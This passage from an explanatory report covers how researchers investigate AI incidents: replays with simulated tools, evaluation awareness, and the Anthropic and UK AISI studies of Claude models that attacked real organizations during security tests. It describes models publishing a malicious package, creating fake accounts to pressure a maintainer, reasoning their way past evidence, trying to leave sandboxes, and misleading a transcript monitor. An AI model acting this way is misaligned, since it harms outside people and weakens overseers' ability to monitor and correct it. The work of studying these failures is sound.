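Simulated tools can also affect how a judge scores the result. *Gecko* (2026) used a language model to judge whether an agent had completed its task. The judge correctly labeled 96.7% of successful runs when the responses came from real tools, but only 91.3% when they came from simulated ones. It correctly labeled 87.5% of failed runs in both conditions. An investigator who used such a judge with simulated tools could therefore report a higher failure rate even if the agent worked equally well.

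### Plausible outputs and wrong causes

Williams and colleagues tested how realistic their simulated tools were by giving a judge based on GPT-5.4 the beginning of a Codex task and two continuations, one real and one from a replay, and asking it to pick the real one. The judge mistook the replay for the real continuation 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

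The same judge easily spotted the replays without the aids, so a poor judge doesn't explain the score near 50%. The aids must have removed most of the signs it relied on. The result is also impressive because GPT-5.4 wrote the real continuations and GPT-5.5 the replayed ones, so the judge could look for differences between the models as well as between the tools.

Later replays were a little easier to spot. The replays fooled the judge 42% of the time when OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 42.6% for the later GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had by then switched to GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, so either less realistic replays or a better judge could explain the change.

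The judge checks whether a simulated output is plausible, but a plausible output can lack the detail that caused the original failure. For example, if an outdated airline policy page caused the incident, the simulator could return a current page that looks at least as genuine. The database of past responses could make this worse, because it steers the simulator toward what tools usually return, and incidents often begin with something unusual. So the simulator could become more convincing on average but less useful for reproducing a particular incident.

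The failure rates are better evidence. OpenAI says that when GPT-5.4 repeated its own Codex tasks with simulated tools, its rates of misbehavior matched those in real use "just about, within error bars." Replays of GPT-5.6 Sol also forecast more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when employees began using the model.

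Forecasting requires only that failure rates match. An investigator also needs the failures to have the same causes, and matching rates can't establish that, because a replay can lose some failures from one mechanism and gain as many from another. A more direct test would be to change the suspected tool output in both the original and simulated environments. If correcting the airline's policy page reduces failures by 90% with the real search tool but by only 20% with the simulated one, most of the failures in the simulation have some other cause.

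### When a model recognizes a test

Removing parts of a conversation can also make it look like a test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently, so the reproduction can change the behavior the investigator is trying to observe.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its *alignment*, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also looked for *metagaming*, a broader category covering any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model.

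| | Classed as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Same-model replays | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Traditional alignment tests | 99.99–100% | 1.20–26.80% | 61.87–76.03% |
| Traditional capability tests | 98.89–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.06% |

GPT-5.2 classified 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of each group of traditional evaluations. The replays kept the real user's words and the preceding conversation, which evidently gave few signs of a test. The model recognized traditional evaluations mostly by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved school assignments or users trying out the model's abilities.

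A simplified reproduction often has the same features. Suppose a chatbot makes a false promise at the end of a long, irritable exchange with a customer. An engineer reduces the exchange to one question with a clear right answer and sends it 200 times. Each attempt runs without the other 199 in the model's context, but it still looks more like an exam than a conversation with a customer. If the model behaves more carefully in exams, the failure rate falls, and the engineer may attribute the drop to one of the facts she removed.

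OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that o3, an earlier reasoning model, sometimes remarked that a scenario looked like a test of alignment, and that experiments had shown that this awareness affected how often it misbehaved. Such awareness doesn't always make a model behave better. In several scenarios, o3 still misbehaved at a high rate while reasoning at length about hidden tests and graders. A model may guess wrongly what the tester wants, or take more risks because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

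Small changes to a prompt can affect how much a model reasons about the evaluation. In one scenario, the researchers told the model that OpenAI would not deploy it if it scored above a certain threshold on a set of questions. In a second version, they told it that OpenAI would not deploy it if it scored below the threshold. During training, reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly in the first version but not in the second. An investigator who simplifies a prompt may unintentionally change what the model appears to have at stake.

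These measurements also miss any case in which a model recognizes a test without mentioning it. In another scenario, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% between a late stage of o3's training and its release, while misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not tell whether the model had stopped reasoning about oversight or had only stopped writing it down.

Models seem to detect replays of programming tasks more easily than replays of chats. In September 2026, OpenAI reported replaying 54,218 internal Codex tasks with two models. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI notes that these rates are not strictly comparable because several models produced the original traffic. It considers the judge's 42.6% more informative about evaluation awareness. This is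 not very convincing, because that figure measures whether GPT-5.6 Sol can pick out a replay when shown the real run beside it, not whether Astra suspects a test while working on the task. In the replays' favor, the rates of metagaming were almost identical in real and replayed Codex tasks.

OpenAI also checked whether the awareness had distorted its main result. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior in these replays, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced any suspicion, Astra received about 57% fewer flags. Stated awareness therefore does not explain why Astra behaved better, though unstated awareness still could.

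The UK AI Security Institute had the same difficulty with a harsher test of Astra, in which other language models simulated every tool. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. The institute has not yet established whether Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognized a simulation. If so, these runs are much weaker evidence of how it would act on real systems. A model can also wrongly believe it is in a simulation, as Claude did when it gained unauthorized access to real systems in 2026.

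### Public conversations in place of private logs

Outside investigators rarely have access to a company's conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether public ones could replace them. They used WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had let researchers publish their chats in return for free access to the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The team took 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply.

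Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Conversations that are two or three years old can therefore still produce useful forecasts, although 63.9% accuracy is too low to settle a close comparison between two models.

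Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's private reasoning, which the grader had used to identify deceptive behavior. Without it, the average error for these kinds of misbehavior rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that chance could explain. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that removing the reasoning increased errors more for some behaviors, and roughly tripled them when the grader judged whether a model was hiding its uncertainty.

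Replaying public conversations can reveal a fault that did not exist when the conversations took place. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to its rate in real use, even though the earlier replies in those chats came from models that did not do this. An outsider who hears of a new behavior could therefore use WildChat to check whether a model has it and roughly how common it is. Testing 100,000 conversations gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a behavior that occurs three times per 100,000.

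An outside researcher using WildChat and the API could not reproduce a particular user's incident, because WildChat does not contain that user's conversation. She would also be at a disadvantage compared with Sheahan and Carroll, who generated the replies with OpenAI's own safety and sampling software. She would probably have a different system prompt and tools, and the error in the GPT-5.4 forecast for calculator hacking shows how much the environment can matter.

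WildChat is least useful for predicting how agents misbehave. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll identified six kinds of misbehavior most closely connected with agents, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Prediction errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Calculator hacking is one of the six, but the good result for GPT-5.1 did not extend to the whole group. Sheahan and Carroll call for newer public collections that include long tasks and tool use. Until those exist, an outsider investigating a failed agent will usually need the company's record of what the tools returned.

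## Claude's unauthorized access to real systems in 2026: replaying and editing transcripts

In 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of several real organizations during security tests. Anthropic had a record of each run, including what the tools returned, but a full replay would have meant attacking the same organizations again. Its researchers instead resumed the transcripts from chosen points, edited what the model saw, and asked it what it was doing.

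### Five incidents

Anthropic published its assessment of four incidents on September 9. All four happened in *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and find hidden data. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. None of the prompts specified which systems it could attack. As usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products.

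| Model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, which 15 outside machines installed |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, copying and altering user records |
| Internal research model | 1 | Lost its target when the machine shut down, entered an unrelated organization's system, and stopped after recognizing a real company |
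| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Made its own target unreachable, tried eight times to give up, and entered an unrelated party's system |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a fifth incident, in a test it had deliberately connected to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 acted against real people and organizations outside the exercise, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

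UK AISI gives a different count, 10 runs out of 122, because it includes the other models that attempted the same exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to The Record, the institute said its own "evaluation design choices and specific configurations" had enabled the behavior to some degree.

### Three explanations for the attacks

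In July, Anthropic described the incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures. Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the internet it could reach was simulated, and Anthropic took this as a sincere belief. CyberScoop reported that Mythos 5 had pointed to a system date in 2026 as proof that it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's statements.

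The attacks could have been an honest mistake. They could also have come from *biased reasoning*, in which the model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, or from *recklessness*, a willingness to do harm to finish the task. These explanations predict different results when researchers change the transcript:

| Explanation | If the model gets clearer signs that the target is real | If a fresh copy judges the same evidence |
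|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | It changes its mind and stops | The copy also takes it for a simulation |
| Biased reasoning | It explains the signs away until they leave no room for doubt | The copy often recognizes a real system |
| Recklessness | It may admit the target is real, but continues | No clear prediction |

More than one explanation can be right, and Anthropic thinks that both biased reasoning and recklessness contributed.

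Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that telling Claude it had no internet access, when it did, may have led it to question whether the systems it saw were real. Anthropic now asks testers to write such limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open, so the model has no contradiction to explain.

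### Continuing from the same point

In *resampling*, researchers cut a transcript at a chosen action and have the same model write what comes next many times. This keeps the earlier text and the model version, but not the original tools. To continue for more than one step, Anthropic's researchers had another Claude model simulate the tools. OpenAI's Codex replays also used simulated tools.

Resampling showed Anthropic that the internal research model's decision to stop its attack was unusual, and so less reassuring than it had first looked. The model had stopped once it recognized that it was attacking a real company, but when Anthropic restarted the transcript from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts.

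The model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions. If its decisions depended heavily on one another, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

### Making the target look real

Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript at action 58, when the model was still exploring, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the package. At each point, the researchers made the preceding tool output look more real or more simulated, for instance by adding genuine or fake certificate details, and then ran the model for five turns.

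At action 67, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs with the realistic version, up from about 11%, but it went outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with either version. This is evidence against an honest mistake, because a model that was wrong about its surroundings should have become more careful as it grew less sure that the target was simulated. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a model can write that something "might" be real and still think it very unlikely.

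Mythos 5 stopped using its original route to publish the package only when a line in the tool output stated that the host was live on the public internet and not an emulated service. With that line present, it took the route in 0% of runs, although in 22% it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead. A model indifferent to real victims would have had no reason to change course, so recklessness alone doesn't explain the attack.

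However, the added line is odd for a tool's output, since network software does not normally report that a host isn't part of a training exercise. Mythos 5 may have taken it as a hint from the exercise's designers that this route was off limits. If so, it was obeying an instruction rather than changing its mind about the evidence. Making an edit more explicit also makes it less like anything in the original run.

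A plain reminder of which systems were in scope also worked, but its effect faded within a few turns. When the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays. When one of the model's own turns followed the reminder, it stopped in 55%, and when three did, it stopped in 40%. Without a reminder it never stopped. The other two incidents that Anthropic studied in depth showed the same pattern. An investigator who tests a warning only at the final step would therefore overestimate how well it works when given at the start of a thirty-hour run.

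### When the wrong edit suggests indifference

Opus 4.7 had written plainly that its target was a real website with real users. More evidence of that should make no difference, and it made none. Anthropic then changed what the transcript said about permission:

| Edit to the Opus 4.7 transcript | Runs in which it engaged the real company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Registration record showing an established business | 67% |
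| Notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 23%, almost all read-only |
| Message in the user's turn prohibiting access | 0% |

The test with the notice about permission shows that Opus 4.7's actions depended largely on whether it thought the attack was authorized. An investigator who tried only the registration record would have missed this and concluded that the model didn't care whom it harmed. Opus 4.7 was still reckless, because in reruns it questioned who owned the site or who had authorized the attack only 1.5% of the time.

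For the internal research model, the researchers also wrote the opening words of its next piece of reasoning. The model stopped in every run when they wrote that the company was real, and in none when they wrote that it was a simulation. It stopped in 14% of runs with a neutral opening and 5.5% with no added words, so interrupting its reasoning may have had some effect by itself, which makes the neutral opening the better baseline. Even so, the 100% result shows only what the model does after someone has supplied a conclusion that it failed to reach for most of the original run.

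Changing the instructions may be more informative about the cause. Anthropic told the same model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. With that instruction, the model gave up within four turns every time it was restarted just after its target went down. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit, but a configuration fault had disabled the command. In both cases, the lack of a way out seems to have contributed to the attack. A test that ends after a few steps would not include that condition.

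### The same evidence without its context

Anthropic also deliberately removed the context by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident by itself and asking whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly said the system was real after only 1% of its actions, described the outputs as part of the simulation after 72%, and ignored the question after 27%.

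This shows that Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence, which would be unexpected if it had made an honest mistake. But the comparison exaggerates the bias, because the researchers asked the copies a direct question that nobody had asked during the run. They also withheld the false statement that there was no internet access and the parts of the exercise that really were simulated. Someone with good reason to think they are in a simulation will sensibly attribute realistic details to the quality of the simulation.

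The comparison is fairer for the internal research model, because it had deliberately investigated whether its surroundings were real. During the investigation, it read 31% of its evidence as real, while separate copies read 66% of the same evidence as real. When Anthropic replayed the investigation, the model concluded in 75% of runs that it was in a simulation, so its original conclusion was not unusual.

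Reasoning like this can also persuade a reader. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which uses Claude to look for dangerous behavior in transcripts, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left the actions and tool outputs, the system flagged about 50%. Investigators who use a language model to review transcripts should therefore also have it review them without the reasoning.

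### Questioning the model

Because Claude keeps no memory of a finished run, Anthropic cut the transcript at a chosen action, inserted a question from a human and sampled Claude's answers.

Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems, but by action 250 the share had fallen to about 15%. Around action 870, the transcript grew too long for the model, and the software replaced it with a summary, a step called *compaction*. After that, almost none of the answers acknowledged that possibility, even around the time Mythos 5 published the package. After another compaction, near action 1,690, the share rose to about 40%. The summaries evidently changed the model's answers about its situation, so an investigator who replays only the text after a compaction needs to know exactly what the summary contained.

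The answers also depended on who the model was told would read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in ordinary answers and 27% when the researchers promised that operators would not see its reply. When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. These answers contradict each other, so they can't all be honest reports of a stable belief.

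A confession can be as unreliable as a denial. Opus 4.7 initially said that it had authorization in 75% of samples. When the researchers asked who exactly had granted it and whether it covered a real company's live system, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. Because the wording of the question strongly suggested the answer, these concessions show that Opus 4.7 could work out that it had no permission, but not that it knew this during the attack.

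Still, models do not always agree with what an investigator implies. When asked whether its reasoning in its own transcript had been biased, Mythos 5 admitted bias in only about 23% of answers. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 found bias almost every time Anthropic asked them the same question, but they were judging another model's actions, which may be easier to criticize.

### Signs of doubt inside the model

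Anthropic used two tools to look for beliefs that Mythos 5 had not written down. *Natural language autoencoders* turn a model's internal activity into a paragraph of text. The *template lens* scores how closely that activity resembles the activity that usually precedes a particular word.

Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the autoencoders' text described the environment as real, though nothing in the surrounding reasoning suggested this. The template lens found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

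Anthropic rightly treats these results as weak. The autoencoders' descriptions can contain fabricated details, and a description such as "building a justification" may only summarize an argument the model is openly writing. Unlike activation patching, neither tool changes the model's internal activity, so the results cannot show that a hidden doubt influenced the attack.

### AISI's edited summaries

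On October 23, AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of the AISI incident. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, although the two exchanged transcripts and findings as they worked. Anthropic examined all nine runs, while AISI concentrated on the worst one. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI concluded that Mythos 5 had reasoned toward whatever let it continue, which is similar to what Anthropic had concluded earlier about the PyPI attack. Both organizations have a stake in the findings, since Anthropic built the model and AISI ran the test.

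*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's experiments. AISI stopped the transcript when Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code, compacted the transcript, and added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, such as that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. The model then continued for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. AISI ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification, and counted those in which the model prepared an attack as well as those in which it carried one out.

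Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. But when the researchers asked it directly, it needed only about four clarifications to say, more often than not, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they added a section headed with an order not to attack, Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions. But when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

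The original summary had called real people "personas". Järviniemi and colleagues replaced such terms in every version, including the one with no clarifications, so that label cannot have kept the attack going in their replays. The label may have mattered earlier in the run, which the replays don't cover.

These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's, in which a single clear line ended Mythos 5's original plan to publish the package. One likely reason is that Anthropic put its line in the most recent tool output, while AISI put its clarifications in a long summary that also contained a ranked plan for continuing the attack. Anthropic's test of scope reminders had already shown that Mythos 5's own activity could quickly override them. AISI's edits may also have made the summary less believable, because a model that had learned all 16 facts would probably not have written that plan.

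Järviniemi and colleagues found stronger evidence of biased reasoning in the arguments Mythos 5 gave. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited the project's file of instructions for Claude as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, though many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all favoring a simulation. They already knew that the maintainer was real, which may have made them less likely to notice bad arguments for the right answer. But Mythos 5 also used these arguments more often than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

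### Rebuilding the scenario from the beginning

When researchers resample an incident, they give the model a transcript in which the harmful behavior has often already begun, which may be part of why the model continues it. Anthropic and AISI therefore also built new simulated exercises that a model enters without that history of attacks. Anthropic designed one whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. AISI created 100 varied scenarios that opened with a summary of failed attempts.

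| Model | Took a severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

Anthropic's percentages come from 150 runs. The gap between Mythos 5 and the two newest models in the table is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 33% and 31% could easily be chance.

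The two columns measure different things, because Anthropic also counted acts such as faking an identity. Its automated tester also tried to provoke misbehavior, which probably raised the rates. Even so, Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in a third of runs in one set of exercises and almost never in the other. Neither figure estimates how often a model would misbehave this way in ordinary use. In the actual AISI incident, Mythos 5 went out of scope in 21% of runs.

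The matching results for Mythos 5 are also less independent than they look. Both organizations used versions of the same testing software, Petri, and relied heavily on Claude models to simulate tools or grade results, so they could have made the same mistakes.

A rebuilt scenario also changes whether the model's claims about its situation are true. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs in Anthropic's exercise, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but claimed that the people were bots or actors. Such claims were false in the original incidents but true in the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting harmful behavior as important evidence anyway, because Mythos 5 made the same claim when real people were at risk. This is sensible when judging whether a model is safe, but it doesn't help an investigator decide whether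 the model sincerely believed the claim in a past incident.

### What a later model can show

Running a newer model on an old transcript can show whether it would take the same next step. When models were run from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 itself declined to continue in about 23% of samples, Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Opus 5 in all of them. Because the input is the same, the difference must come from the models. But Opus 5 almost never declined at the corresponding point in the internal research model's transcript, so a model that declines in one incident may not decline in another. An old transcript also contains a long series of actions that the newer model might never have taken.

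These tests cannot show why Mythos 5 failed, because the newer models differ from it in many ways and any of those differences could have lowered the rate. The results also don't show steady improvement. In Anthropic's exercise, the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in 21% and 22% of runs, less often than either Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. But Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four separate runs, so a low rate in this exercise is poor evidence that a model would avoid a different mistake.

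Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its *sandbox*, the closed environment in which it runs, but the company's own chart shows that Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%. Opus 5 tried in 15% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

The improvement may come partly from models recognizing the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on how much of the improvement comes from better training. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot separate the two explanations.

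Anthropic has better evidence about training from two versions of the same model. It took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further with more exercises that reward accepting a limit or accepting that a task is impossible. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the copy averaged 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. The two versions shared the first part of their training, which leaves fewer other explanations for the difference. Anthropic had removed early versions of these exercises from Mythos 5's training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and now calls the removal a mistake. It still has not found a single root cause.

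### How the first search missed an incident

Anthropic began looking through its records in July, after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs, as quoted in Willison (2026). Two of the three organizations whose systems Claude had entered had not noticed, according to CyberScoop.

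Anthropic had searched only the transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and used AI agents for the search. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents. These transcripts included the January attack by the early version of Opus 4.6.

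In its next search, Anthropic no longer assumed it knew which tests were connected to the internet. It scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many with no link to security testing, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

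Finding four known incidents is a modest test of a search. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four. The known incidents were also alike, since all came from exercises built by the same outside company. Claude did the reviewing, and the content of some transcripts may have led it to conclude that nothing was wrong, as happened when Anthropic's monitor reviewed the Mythos 5 transcript.

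The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents for an initial eight weeks, and AISI is also sharing its own records with METR. According to Bot Mutiny, AISI discovered its incident when its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network on July 28, and it read through the transcripts only after that.

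## Locating the cause inside the model: short prompts and full transcripts

Anthropic's tools only read Mythos 5's internal activity. To show that something inside a model causes a failure, researchers have to change it and see whether the failure changes too. They usually do this on prompts of a sentence or two, so, as with bug slippage, they may find a real mechanism that had nothing to do with the incident.

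### Copying values between runs

Language models pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer has *attention heads*, which move information from one token's position to another, and a block of neurons that processes the information at each position. These components produce lists of numbers called *activations*. In *activation patching*, a researcher copies an activation from one run into another and measures how the output changes.

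*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method takes three runs. In the invented airline example, the healthy run might contain a policy page that begins "We exclude cancellations due to illness", and the failing run one that begins "We refund cancellations due to illness". The researcher runs both prompts and saves the activations. She then runs the failing prompt again, replaces one component's activation with the one saved from the healthy run, and lets the rest of the computation continue.

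Let *m* be the model's raw score for answering "no" minus its raw score for answering "yes". The share of the effect that the patch restores is

(*m*patched − *m*failing) / (*m*healthy − *m*failing).

If *m* is 2 in the healthy run, −3 in the failing run and 1 in the patched run, the share is (1 + 3) / (2 + 3) = 0.8, so patching that one component restores 80% of the difference. The share can exceed 1 if the patch overshoots, or fall below 0 if it makes the answer worse.

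The researcher can also copy the failing value into the healthy run to see whether that value alone causes the failure. She can repeat such tests to assemble a *circuit*, a group of components and connections that accounts for most of the model's behavior on a task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) score whole circuits with the same kind of ratio, which they call *faithfulness*. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone behaves like the full model.

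### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* helps a researcher who doesn't yet know what to look for. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They first trained a more readable imitation of the model's neurons, built from 30 million *features*, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept. The graph for a particular prompt has nodes for the active features, and connections that estimate how much one feature contributes to another or to the answer. It also has nodes for the imitation's errors, which researchers can't interpret.

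One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut that skipped Texas. Because the graph describes the imitation, Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

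### Why researchers shorten the prompt

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding one of these circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. The method captured only a fraction of Claude's computation, and Anthropic would have to improve it to handle thousands of words. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also treated the model's attention as fixed, so their graphs do not show why a model drew on one passage instead of another. An investigator studying a long conversation with several documents may want to know this.

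The main difficulty is the size of the attribution graph. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) calculates that a graph covering four layers, with 128 active features per token in each layer, has 250 × 4 × 128 = 128,000 possible nodes for a 250-token conversation. By the same calculation, the 900,000-token Claude Code session that Cherny described would have about 460 million. Researchers therefore often exclude long inputs. For example, *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to predict whether a model's code is correct, skips any prompt longer than 550 characters, or roughly ninety words.

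The tools have improved since 2025. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model for the slow work of grouping related features. On questions like the one about Dallas, it found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts, and the researchers then used it to annotate 1,000 graphs. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, now offers graphs that include attention, though for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Neither advance reduces the amount of text to analyze in a long transcript.

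Der and colleagues do reduce the size, by averaging a model's activations over each turn of a conversation before extracting features. Ten turns then give about 5,000 possible nodes, however long the turns are. They used this method on a 14-turn conversation in which a model refused a user's requests, then complied, then produced repetitive nonsense. They traced the nonsense back to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and traced that feature back to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. When they used ordinary per-token features, they traced the nonsense to "chemical compound names" and "JSON" instead.

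Of these methods, this one comes closest to what an incident investigator needs, but averaging discards detail. A judge matching a list of features to the right text out of ten succeeded 95% of the time with per-token features and 74% with averaged ones. An investigator could therefore miss an incident that depended on one word in a policy page. Der and colleagues also checked their graphs against real interventions in 300 conversations of two to six turns, and the estimates became less accurate as the conversations grew longer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), which presents the same work, describes studying transcripts through per-token features as still "unwieldy".

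Long inputs take less compute to analyze with activation patching. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) note in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that an approximate version can score every component with two forward passes and one backward pass. But patching requires a run without the failure that matches the failing run position by position. Researchers can easily write a matching pair of single sentences, but two runs of a long agent task may make different tool calls within a few steps, after which their positions no longer correspond.

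### One task, several circuits

The best-known circuit comes from studying a single kind of sentence. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) examined how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The proposed circuit finds the names, discards any that appear twice, and outputs the one that remains.

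Two years later, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit on sentences where this procedure should fail. They added "Mary was happy" so that both names appeared twice, and then another sentence so that Mary appeared three times. They measured how strongly the full model, and the circuit on its own, preferred the right name:

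| Sentence | Full model | Circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Both names appear twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The full model's confidence fell while the circuit's stayed high, so the circuit no longer described the model. Nainani and colleagues traced the difference to the test itself. Researchers isolate the circuit by disabling every path outside it, including, in this case, the paths that would have signaled the second "Mary" to the circuit. The circuit could therefore detect only the repeated "John", and it always gave the correct answer. The full model still had those paths, so it could detect both repeated names.

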